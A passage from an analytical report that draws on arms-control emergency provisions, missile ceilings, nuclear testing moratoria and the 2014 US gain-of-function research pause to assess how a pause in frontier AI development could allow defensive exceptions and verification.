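Outsiders can hardly settle the dispute because they do not know everything that Israel approved. The MFO avoids publicity and stopped publishing its annual report in 2015, after people used the reports for political ends. That discretion helped both governments agree quickly, but it also removed the public record that could now show which deployments were meant to be temporary. Egypt still coordinates with Israel through this channel, as it did for a live-fire exercise in Sinai in April 2026, according to Africanews' *Egypt conducts live-fire military exercise conducted near Israeli border* (2026), although some Israeli media treated the exercise as a threat.

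### The limits on Europe's flanks

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) raised the same problem among many more countries. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it in November 1990. It capped each bloc's weapons overall and set separate limits for the northern and southern edges of Europe, known as the flanks. These included Norway, Iceland, Greece and Turkey on NATO's side, and Bulgaria, Romania and four Soviet military districts, including Leningrad and the North Caucasus, on the other. Without the flank limits, the Soviet Union could have moved the tanks it was withdrawing from central Europe to the borders of Norway and Turkey.

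Article V of the treaty, which is published by the OSCE, Europe's main intergovernmental security organisation, sets the ceilings for each bloc. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states divided its allowance in 1992, and Russia received a modest share. The last column gives the looser limits the parties later agreed for the same territory.

| Weapons in the flank area | Each bloc, active units | Russia, active units | Russia, including storage | Russia, original area after the 1996 revision |
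|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 4,700 | 700 | 1,300 | 1,800 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 5,900 | 580 | 1,380 | 3,700 |
| Artillery pieces | 6,000 | 1,280 | 1,680 | 2,400 |

Article V also lets a country temporarily send extra weapons into the flank area, up to 153 tanks, 241 armoured vehicles and 140 artillery pieces in any one state, if it notifies the other parties by the start of the deployment. This gives observers a number to check without requiring anyone to approve the deployment.

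### Did the limits hamper Russia in Chechnya?

Russia sent its army into Chechnya, a breakaway republic in the North Caucasus, in December 1994. It argued that the flank limits prevented an adequate response to the unrest in the south. The argument had some merit, because Russia had to spread 580 active armoured vehicles over two regions, from the Norwegian border to the Caucasus. The negotiators in 1990 had in mind a Soviet attack on NATO, not a rebellion inside Russia, and the allowance for temporary deployments was far too small for a war of this size.

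But the dates are evidence against the claim that the treaty held Russia back. President Boris Yeltsin had asked NATO's leaders to lift the flank limits in September 1993, 15 months before the invasion. The flank limits did not become binding until 17 November 1995, when the war was already 11 months old, and Russia exceeded them that day. According to the encyclopedia article *CFE Treaty*, Russia complied with the treaty's overall ceilings and broke only the regional limits.

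The treaty also left Russia room to fight an internal conflict. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article III* explains that a country's first 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles in internal security forces did not count towards the limits. A country could keep up to 600 of these on the flanks, more than Russia's whole allowance of active armoured vehicles there. Internal security forces exist to suppress rebellions, although their vehicles could not fully replace an army's tanks and artillery.

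The parties revised the limits in May 1996. They kept the numerical ceilings for the flank zone but removed four Russian regions (Pskov, Volgograd, Rostov and Astrakhan) and one Ukrainian region from it, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) notes. This let Russia keep more weapons in the original area, and gave it until May 1999 to meet the old ceilings in the smaller zone. The revision also confirmed that Russia could use the allowance for temporary deployments on its own territory.

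The parties responded slowly to the emergency, agreeing to the change 32 months after Yeltsin's request and 17 months after the invasion. They applied it provisionally from then on, but it did not fully enter into force until May 1997, nearly nine months after the war ended. The change also affected areas far from the war. It took Pskov, which borders Estonia and Latvia and lies about 2,000 kilometres from Chechnya, out of the zone, but left Chechnya itself inside.

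The limits therefore probably did little to hamper Russia's military response, but they made it illegal from November 1995 and gave other countries a reason to object. The war gave Russia a better argument for a change it already wanted, but it was more than a pretext, since Russia's fear of instability in the Caucasus was real.

Russia exceeded the limits again when it sent troops back into Chechnya in the autumn of 1999. This time it told the other parties, promised to comply once the fighting allowed, and announced about two years later that it had done so. The exception ended, perhaps because Russia had declared it and other governments kept asking about it.

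By then the parties had negotiated a broader revision, which mostly set limits by country instead of by zone, as RFE/RL explains. It never came into force, because NATO countries would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007, when it was still demanding an end to the flank limits, and left in 2023. Most of the other parties then suspended theirs, according to doc.surf's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. The 1996 concession had not resolved the flank dispute, though that dispute was only one of several reasons for the collapse.

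### How far the comparison with AI holds

Israel quickly consented to more Egyptian troops in Sinai because both governments feared the same militants. Norway and Turkey did not share Russia's problem in Chechnya, and more Russian tanks near their borders endangered them. AI developers could face either situation. An attack on software that they all use would resemble Sinai, and competing companies did work together to repair PHP. A fault in one company's model would be closer to Chechnya, because its rivals may gain customers while the model is out of service.

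It was also fairly low-risk for Egypt to move troops before getting approval, because Israel could see what it was doing. Tanks are easy to recognise and to count from a helicopter, and their owner can send them home. Inspectors can see a data centre, but not what its chips are doing. A company also cannot fully undo an emergency training run, because even if it deletes the new model, its staff will remember how they built it. Its rivals would therefore have more reason than Israel did to insist on approval in advance.

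The Sinai procedure would be fast enough for some AI emergencies and too slow for others. The PHP repair took 71 days, so the developers could have waited four days for permission to use a restricted model. But the agents behind the print-server attack broke into dozens of organisations within an hour. Even an inspection within 48 hours, which the Sinai treaty guaranteed, would often come too late, because some training runs that a pause would restrict take only a few hours. An inspector who arrived two days later would have to rely on the company's logs.

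The Sinai agreement also had only two parties and a mediator both trusted. The CFE treaty had about 30 parties, and changing its limits took years. A pause among six American companies would fall between the two. One that included Chinese developers would also need a mediator acceptable to both governments, and none exists for AI.

The lasting Egyptian presence suggests that an expiry date does little if both sides find it convenient to renew. Israel benefited from the Egyptian troops for years and had no reason to send them home until relations soured, and by then Egypt had come to rely on them. An AI exemption for defensive work in general would be more likely to persist than one for a single training run, because the run ends by itself. The risk would be greater if every developer could use the general exemption, since none would then have much reason to ask for its end.

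## How do arms control treaties provide for emergencies?

Most treaties that limit weapons let a government that feels threatened decide how to respond and require it only to tell the other parties, because few governments will let a rival decide whether they may defend themselves. Egypt was an exception, since it had to ask Israel before sending more troops into Sinai. Most treaties give each party a right to withdraw, or a right to exceed a limit if a country outside the treaty does. Many also set up commissions or direct lines through which governments can explain what they are doing. Between 1958 and 1961, the nuclear powers tried pausing nuclear tests without a treaty. The way that pause ended persuaded American military leaders to accept a test ban only if the United States stayed ready to test again.

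### Withdrawal after "extraordinary events"

The August 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water contains a withdrawal clause that later treaties copied. Article IV, in the text held by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1964), lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have endangered its supreme interests. Each government judges for itself whether an event is extraordinary, and the others cannot block its withdrawal, but it must give them three months' notice.

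The later missile treaties lengthened the notice to six months and required a withdrawing party to state which events had endangered it. The United States has left two of them. In December 2001 it gave notice under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against long-range missiles. It argued that hostile states and groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction and that some were developing long-range missiles. Construction of interceptor silos in Alaska began within days of the treaty's end in June 2002, but the first interceptor was not in place until 2004, so the six-month notice period delayed the programme very little.

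The United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles more quickly in practice. It had accused Russia since 2014 of breaking the treaty. In February 2019 it gave six months' notice of withdrawal and immediately suspended its own obligations in response to the Russian breach. It tested a missile of a banned type on 18 August, 16 days after the treaty ended. Both disputes had lasted for years, so neither shows how the clause would work in a sudden emergency.

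The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons, requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of the 1993 notice remained. The other parties have never settled whether this was lawful.

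A government that withdraws from a treaty also has to persuade others that it had good reason. Even conclusive evidence of cheating might not be enough, according to the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara*, a July 1963 paper for the US defence secretary. The Americans had just had this difficulty with signs of Soviet atmospheric tests in June, and the memorandum predicted some ambiguity in every case except a flagrant violation.

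A right to leave a pause after three months would not help an AI developer respond to an attack that lasts hours. The developer would also have to abandon the whole pause to retrain one model, which would give its rivals a reason to do the same.

### Exceeding a limit when an outsider does

The interwar naval treaties had a more flexible provision, the escalator clause. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept these caps. Article 21 let any of the three capped countries exceed its limits if it believed that new ships built by a country outside the caps materially affected its security. It first had to tell the other two how large an increase it needed and why, and they could then increase their own fleets in proportion. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons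 of old destroyers that it would otherwise have scrapped.

A second London treaty, which Britain, France and the United States signed in 1936, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and had a similar clause. Japan had walked out of the negotiations, and in November 1937 it secretly began building the battleship *Yamato*. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was staying within the limit, and Japan refused. They invoked the clause at the end of March and agreed on a new ceiling of 45,000 tons on 30 June, almost five months after their request. The *Yamato* came to about 64,000 tons. The delay did little harm, because a battleship took years to build.

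A pause among American developers could include such a clause in case DeepSeek or another outsider made progress. Each company could then exceed the limit in the area where the outsider had moved ahead, while keeping to the rest of the agreement. It would have to explain its decision to its partners but would not need their permission. The clause would work only if the companies knew what the outsider had built. Every exception would also spread, since the other parties could match it. The clause would not cover a fault in a company's own model or an attack with tools that already exist.

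### Commissions and hotlines

The missile agreements of 1972 led to a Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials met at least twice a year to discuss compliance and changes in circumstances. In early 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling the old missile launchers it had to remove as it brought new submarines into service. Its delegates admitted in the commission that 41 launchers were late and promised to finish by 1 June. The Americans asked that no more of the new submarines begin sea trials until then. The Soviet Union agreed and kept both promises.

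The commission had in effect turned a breach into a temporary exception that had an end date and gave the other side something in return. The Soviet delegates helped by admitting the delay before the Americans raised it. But a commission that meets twice a year would be far too slow for most AI incidents, unless its members could confer within hours.

Governments use hotlines for emergencies that need a faster response. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct teleprinter line the following June, and it opened on 30 August 1963. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it, and President Lyndon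 Johnson told Moscow over the line that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war.

The planned American and Chinese line for AI incidents could serve the same purpose. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir argues that Cold War arms control survived less through treaties than through such channels. He thinks they require little trust, because each side gains from not being misread, whatever the other does. But messages about AI would be harder to verify, because a rival cannot watch a training run from outside the way Soviet ships following the American fleet in 1967 could watch what the aircraft did.

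### The testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The 1958 pause in nuclear testing is the closest precedent for a pause that rests on matching promises. Senator J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, recounted its history in the Senate debate recorded in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963). In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing provided the Western powers did not test. In August President Dwight Eisenhower, whose own test series was ending, offered to stop for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. The Americans tested until the end of October. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, then stopped too. Eisenhower said these two tests had freed the United States from its pledge, but that it would continue the suspension "for the time being".

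Neither side signed anything. Negotiators worked on a treaty, but Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would discover how much they had exaggerated their arsenal, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The promises weakened as the talks continued. In 1959 the Soviet Union said it would not test unless a Western power did first. That December, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but said it would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, began testing in 1960, and the Soviet government said that further French tests might compel it to resume.

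On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of some 50 nuclear tests, including the most powerful explosion in history. It had announced the decision only two days earlier. The American intelligence official Herbert Scoville later estimated that the Soviet Union had been preparing the logistics since the spring, with a heavy build-up probably from July, and had worked vigorously on new designs since 1958, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. Khrushchev blamed Western threats of war over Germany, according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*.

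President John F. Kennedy's government held the Soviet Union alone responsible for the resumption of nuclear tests. In *White House Statement on Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Kennedy called it a "unilateral decision" made in complete disregard of the United Nations. Fulbright regretted the resumption but said it was different from breaking a treaty, because the two sides had only exchanged statements of intention. The Soviet Union could also point to the French tests to argue, though weakly, that a Western power had gone first.

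The United States could respond quickly only with underground tests, as other kinds took much longer. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later. According to the White House, it was a low-yield explosion in Nevada that produced no fallout.

| Kind of test | How soon after the Soviet resumption the United States was able or willing to test |
|---|---|
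| Underground | 14 days |
| In the atmosphere | Almost eight months |
| In outer space | About two years, as Glenn Seaborg, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, estimated |

The eight months reflect more than technical readiness. Kennedy first offered to ban all tests that produced fallout, and Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* describes months of hesitation before he decided to resume them. But underground tests seemed a poor substitute in the meantime, since Seaborg thought they were hard to carry out effectively and fast enough.

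The moratorium had not stopped work on weapons in either country. Fulbright noted that the American laboratories had increased their staff. Time's *The Atom* reported that by 1962 they had some 30 weapons designs from the moratorium years waiting for full tests, and concluded that keeping to the moratorium had penalised the United States. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe found that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas. The damage was limited, however, and in 1963 American military leaders still considered their country clearly ahead in its ability to wage strategic nuclear war.

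Kennedy wanted future agreements to let inspectors look for preparations for tests as well as the tests themselves. A pause by AI developers raises the same problem, because a company could collect data, write code and reserve chips throughout the pause, then start a large training run as soon as it decided to leave. An inspector who checked only for training would find nothing wrong until the run began.

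### Readiness as a condition of the 1963 test ban

When negotiators finished the limited test ban in the summer of 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had the events of 1961 in mind. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated 12 August, they supported ratification if the country adopted adequate safeguards, including:

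- an aggressive programme of underground tests, which the treaty allowed;
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
- the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly if national security required it or the Soviet Union broke the treaty;
- better means of detecting violations and of following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

The Joint Chiefs considered three months' notice short enough for an American withdrawal. They worried more that the Soviet Union would abandon the treaty without notice and begin another long series of tests, and only readiness would help against that. They thought secret Soviet tests would matter little if the safeguards stayed in place. Their most serious reservation was that "euphoria" would make the West less vigilant and less willing to spend money on defence.

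Kennedy's government promised the safeguards, and the Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19. According to a Department of Defense chronology, the Joint Chiefs were still reporting on the safeguards in 1977 and judged the readiness to test adequate. But readiness was expensive to maintain, and testing never had to resume. At one stage the government halved its contractors' support for readiness and ended the joint exercises, so resuming tests would have taken longer.

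This is the clearest case of holding back while staying ready to resume, and AI developers could copy much of it. A company could keep its training staff together during a pause, reserve chips for repairs and practise an emergency retraining. The table above suggests that it should practise the exact task it expects to need. The underground tests of 1961 did not prepare the United States for testing in the Pacific, and similarly, a company that can fine-tune a model within days may not be able to restart pretraining as fast.

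Readiness to resume a restricted activity also makes it easier to break an agreement. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would therefore remove the means to resume quickly, whereas the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep such means. The Joint Chiefs' approach suits a pause of months, in which each party needs reassurance that it can recover if another cheats. It suits a ban of decades less well, because every party would remain able to resume quickly.

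The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, argues that by exempting underground tests, the treaty made them routine and so helped both superpowers develop new weapons. Some of these tests released radioactive gas that crossed borders, which might have breached the treaty. Documents that the National Security Archive (2013) published show that the two governments avoided criticizing each other publicly over such cases. Their tolerance preserved the treaty, though at some risk to people's health. An exemption for safety research in an AI pause could grow in a similar way.

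### Are missile ceilings a good model for AI?

Amodei has compared a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the Cold War ceilings on missiles. According to DT Next, he argues that a country that slows from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress loses little strategic advantage and may become safer. The missile ceilings likewise limited the destruction each side could cause but left each able to deter the other.

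The 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of American and Soviet land-based launchers and allowed up to 710 launchers on American submarines and 950 on Soviet ones. Each side counted the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them.

Critics reply that AI offers nothing similar to count. In The New Indian Express, Sinha writes that a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering questions about recipes. He says that Amodei's proposal requires a "speedometer nobody has built". Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

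Satellite images in the 1970s could not always show which missiles carried several warheads. At two Soviet sites, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, missiles with one warhead and missiles with several stood in silos that looked alike. In the second SALT treaty, of 1979, the Soviet Union agreed to count all of the roughly 180 launchers there as if they held missiles with several warheads. An AI agreement could similarly treat every large data centre as a training site unless its owner proved otherwise. That would make verification easier but would burden the many data centres that only run models for customers, including security teams.

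The 1972 SALT agreement capped launchers, which negotiators could count, but not warheads, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to put more warheads on each missile. Developers under a limit on pretraining would have a similar incentive to put more effort into later training.

Inspectors who live on site are a better precedent for AI than satellites. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, and arms control has used similar inspectors. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both teams could confirm that the plants shipped no banned missiles, without learning everything that went on inside. Checking what leaves a site is not enough for AI, because a company can use a model without moving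 it anywhere. Evaluators therefore need access to the inside and will see more secrets.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, regards the conflict between verification and secrecy as the central difficulty. Additional checks give a rival more valuable information, but protecting that information leaves more doubt about compliance. Governments make a political choice about how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on underground tests, while Washington asked for seven. They never agreed, and the treaty did not cover underground tests.

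Daley is more hopeful than Sinha about computing power, because data centres and their power supplies are visible and an agreement could oblige their owners to produce records of how they used the chips. He examines an agreement between the United States and China under which each country would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it, but could still go ahead. This would suit emergencies better than a ceiling on the size of training runs, because a country would not have to ask permission to train a defensive model. But it would give less protection against dangerous models, because it would reduce the risk of surprise without limiting what the models could do.

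Daley also doubts that Cold War strategic logic applies to AI. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because the two sides were roughly equal and each could destroy the other. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have no comparable reason to accept limits or give warning. Amodei's claim that slowing down has little downside therefore holds only if small leads do not last, and nobody yet knows whether they will.

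### Does a ceiling leave defenders their tools?

A country that has agreed to limit its missiles can still fire the ones it has. The 1963 test ban did not affect the use of nuclear weapons in war, as Fulbright assured the Senate. A pause in AI development could be more restrictive, because defenders may need a model that does not exist yet, and the pause may forbid anyone to train or release it.

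Supporters of a cap can answer that it also leaves existing models usable. The repair of PHP in 2026 supports this argument, since most of the defenders used models already in service. Whether existing models remain adequate for defence depends on which models attackers can get. The negotiators of 1972 limited missile defences as well as missiles, partly so that neither side's existing weapons would lose their value. A pause among leading developers does not give existing models similar protection, because outsiders could still build stronger ones.

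Existing tools also need testing. The Joint Chiefs complained in 1963 that the treaty would prevent them from testing current weapons under realistic conditions. AI developers would face this problem more often, because attackers keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. A cap on new models that still let developers retrain and test existing ones would put defenders much closer to the position of a country under a missile ceiling.

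### Nuclear arms control in 2026

No treaty now limits American and Russian nuclear arsenals. New START capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers until it expired on 5 February 2026, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia stopped admitting inspectors and exchanging data in 2023, although both countries said they were still keeping to the limits.

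The period after New START resembled 1958. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. Russia offered to observe the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but had received no answer by October, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026). Washington wants any new agreement to include China, which refuses while its arsenal is so much smaller. A Chinese AI developer could object to a common ceiling for the same reason.

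A replacement will take time. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in September that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would be so long and meticulous (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that the Cold War model can work for three nuclear powers of similar rank. It describes agreements on the military use of AI as more promising, partly because armed forces adopt new technology slowly. That reasoning does not apply to AI developers, who change their models every few months.

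Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, calls an AI treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Harris predicts that a deadly AI accident will instead lead Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate directly, before anyone has the technology to verify that China has stopped. The nuclear test ban came about somewhat similarly, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and limited only the tests the two sides could detect from a distance. A hurried agreement on AI would probably start with large data centres because they can also be detected from a distance, and leave what happens inside them for later.

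## Did pauses in virus research hamper the response to outbreaks?

A pause in virus research can directly slow the response to an outbreak, because doctors facing a new virus usually have no vaccine or drug for it and depend on ongoing research. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses while MERS was killing people in the Middle East. This is the closest precedent for a research pause during an emergency. The pause delayed useful work on MERS by about two months and some flu research by more than four years. Nobody has shown that either delay made an outbreak worse.

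### What the government stopped in 2014

The experiments were a kind of gain-of-function research. Biologists use the term for any work that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most of it is routine. The controversy began in 2011, when two teams revealed they had altered the bird flu H5N1 so it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it, but it did not pass between humans. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

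In the summer of 2014, US federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1. In *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, Epstein (2025) points out that none of these lapses involved making a virus more dangerous. But they showed that even leading US laboratories had accidents.

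On 17 October the White House paused new funding for any project likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. The U.S. Government (2014) said this covered every strain of flu. Researchers on contracts had to stop, while those with grants were asked to pause voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. The final count was 21, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

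### How the pause reached MERS research

MERS is a coronavirus that people seem to catch from camels. By early November 2014 it had infected more than 900 people and killed over a third of them. It does not make mice ill, so researchers had no small animal for testing vaccines and drugs. Several laboratories were trying to adapt the virus to mice. That would make it more harmful to a mammal, so the pause applied to their work.

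Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, said in MPR News' *How a tilt toward safety stopped a scientist's virus research* (2014) that the government's pause affected most of his projects. He argued that adapting coronaviruses to mice makes them less able to infect human cells, and that mice do not spread them by sneezing. The NIH replied that a virus that becomes more harmful to mammals might also become more harmful to people.

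Kanta Subbarao, a government scientist whose group had developed a mouse model for SARS, wanted to do the same for MERS. In KPBS's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014), she questioned whether it was wise to stop this work during an outbreak. Matthew Frieman of the University of Maryland called it "potentially the worst time" for a pause, because about a dozen new cases had appeared in recent weeks. A flu researcher at a hospital was ordered to stop projects that included tracking circulating flu viruses. Officials had not intended this, and the NIH later sent letters to clarify.

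The microbiologist David Relman of Stanford University defended including SARS and MERS in the definition because they lacked only one trait of a pandemic virus, easy spread between people. He worried most about experiments that would add that trait. To prevent such experiments, the definition stopped other work that was already under way, although Baric knew of no laboratory trying to add the trait.

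### How researchers got exemptions

The pause allowed exemptions from the start. The head of a funding agency could let a project continue by determining in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Epstein stresses the word "urgently", because research that was necessary but could wait did not qualify.

The procedure took longer to work out. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on such research, discussed it at a meeting in late November. According to the minutes (NSABB, 2014), a request went from the official in charge of the grant to an internal committee, then to the leadership of the NIH's infectious disease institute and finally to the NIH director. The NIH also consulted its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), and notified the White House. Researchers had about 90 days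 to submit their material. The board voted 20 to 1 for a statement that, among other things, urged the government to provide a faster process.

The NIH made its first decisions in mid-December, two months after the pause began, when it exempted all five studies using a mouse model for MERS and two flu studies, according to KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014). Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, agreed that coronavirus work should resume because nobody was trying to make those viruses more contagious in humans. The government could probably have avoided the delay by consulting the scientists before it announced the pause, since Inglesby accepted their argument once they had explained it.

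Only three more exemptions followed in the next three years, for a total of 10 out of 21. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had led one of the ferret studies, did not apply for one. He asked the government to define the worrying experiments more precisely so that he could continue the rest of his work.

### A one-year pause that lasted three

The government expected to need 12 months to write a permanent policy. Paul Duprex, a virologist at Boston University who opposed the pause, took some comfort that the process was "not open-ended". The advisory board (NSABB) was due to finish in August 2015, but its working group was still revising a draft in May 2016. The draft, *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), found that only a small subset of gain-of-function research might need extra oversight. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December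 2017, after 38 months.

A review of individual projects replaced the pause. HHS now had to examine any proposal likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. The new definition did not depend on a list of viruses or on results in mice, and it excluded surveillance and vaccine production. Reviewers considered, among other things, whether the possible benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch objects that if the question is defined narrowly enough, the dangerous experiment can always look like the only way to answer it.

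Some research did not restart as soon as the pause ended. According to HHS, two flu projects that had passed scientific review in 2013 went to its reviewers in 2018 and regained their funding only in 2019. One of them studied how the bird flu H7N9 might spread through the air. By the end of 2017, this virus had infected more than 1,500 people and killed about 40% of them, according to WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017). Like MERS, H7N9 was an active threat during the pause, but research on it was delayed far longer.

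HHS reviewed only two more proposals by 2024 and refused to fund the risky part of either. Epstein doubts that so few projects met the definition. In one survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might produce such pathogens. Either these respondents misunderstood the term or most of this work was not being reviewed.

Officials also had to judge cases less obvious than a ferret experiment. The NIH decided the pause did not apply to a grant for bat coronavirus research that included work in Wuhan, China, but it required the researchers to stop and report back if an altered virus grew much better than the original. After the COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, critics argued that the pause should have covered this grant. The NIH says the viruses in that project were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have given rise to it.

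### What the pause cost and what it may have prevented

Most of the evidence of harm comes from researchers' own accounts. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the other ferret study, predicted that vaccines and antiviral drugs would improve more slowly. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the advisory board, feared that the pause "may have delayed vital research". Imperiale and Casadevall (2014), in *Vagueness and costs of the pause on gain-of-function (GOF) experiments*, criticised the government for stopping the work before any meaningful discussion, even though the work presumably already had an extra layer of review. All of them did such research or supported it.

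The later state of MERS research offers a partial check on the pause's effect. In July 2016, *Development of Medical Countermeasures to Middle East Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus* (Uyeki, Erlandson et al., 2016) still described work on vaccines and treatments as preliminary and listed standard animal models among the priorities. By then the mouse studies had been free to continue for 19 months, so a two-month interruption can explain little of the delay. MERS also never became a pandemic; if it had, losing two months would have done far more harm.

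The case that the pause did more good than harm depends on how likely an accident was. Lipsitch gave the board a rough estimate in October 2014, recorded in the minutes, NSABB (2014). He multiplied the rate at which workers in high-security laboratories infect themselves by the chance that a flu-like infection would spread. The table shows his figures and the expected deaths they imply for one laboratory doing such flu research for one year.

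| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker becomes infected | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection then spreads | 5% | 60% |
| Resulting chance of a pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 800 |
| Share of the world's population infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths in a pandemic, out of 7 billion people | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
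| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 1,700 | 1.9 million |

The minutes give a much lower toll for the pandemic, 2 to 140 million deaths, which does not follow from the figures they list. Even that toll would mean at least 200 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Lipsitch acknowledged that vaccinating staff and using stricter laboratories would reduce the risk. If such measures prevented 99% of the spread, the range in the table would fall to 17 deaths at the low end and 19,000 at the high end. Fouchier thought any such calculation was "close to impossible" and that somebody would eventually have to make a judgement call.

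Lipsitch's estimate supports a pause on experiments that could make bird flu contagious in humans. It has little bearing on MERS viruses adapted to mice, since nobody was giving those viruses the ability to spread between people. Lipsitch also argued in 2017 that the riskiest experiments had "done almost nothing to improve our preparedness", which implies that stopping them did little harm to it. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, disagreed about the experiments' value. According to Scientific American, he also noted that the agency had continued to fund some gain-of-function experiments during the pause.

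The two judgements mostly concern different projects. The mouse studies had a clear use in an outbreak and posed little danger to people, and the government should not have stopped them. The flu transmission studies were on hold for years, but they carried most of the risk, and scientists disagreed about whether they helped anyone prepare.

### Moratoria that scientists set themselves

Scientists had twice before paused work voluntarily. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In February 1975 scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards matched to the risk. No epidemic response depended on the postponed experiments during the moratorium.

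In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including those who had led the ferret studies, agreed to a 60-day halt. It covered only work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and experiments with the viruses already made in such work, so surveillance and drug testing could continue. The researchers extended the halt, then ended it themselves after a year, when they judged that some countries had met the conditions for resuming. Waiting was easier because H5N1, though it was killing large numbers of birds, still did not spread between people.

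Both moratoria show that specialists can limit a pause to a narrow part of their own work. Outsiders had less reason to trust the flu researchers' decision to restart in January 2013, because the researchers wanted to do the experiments. A month later, the NIH issued a framework for reviewing proposals for such experiments, which became the model for the 2017 policy.

### The restrictions of 2025

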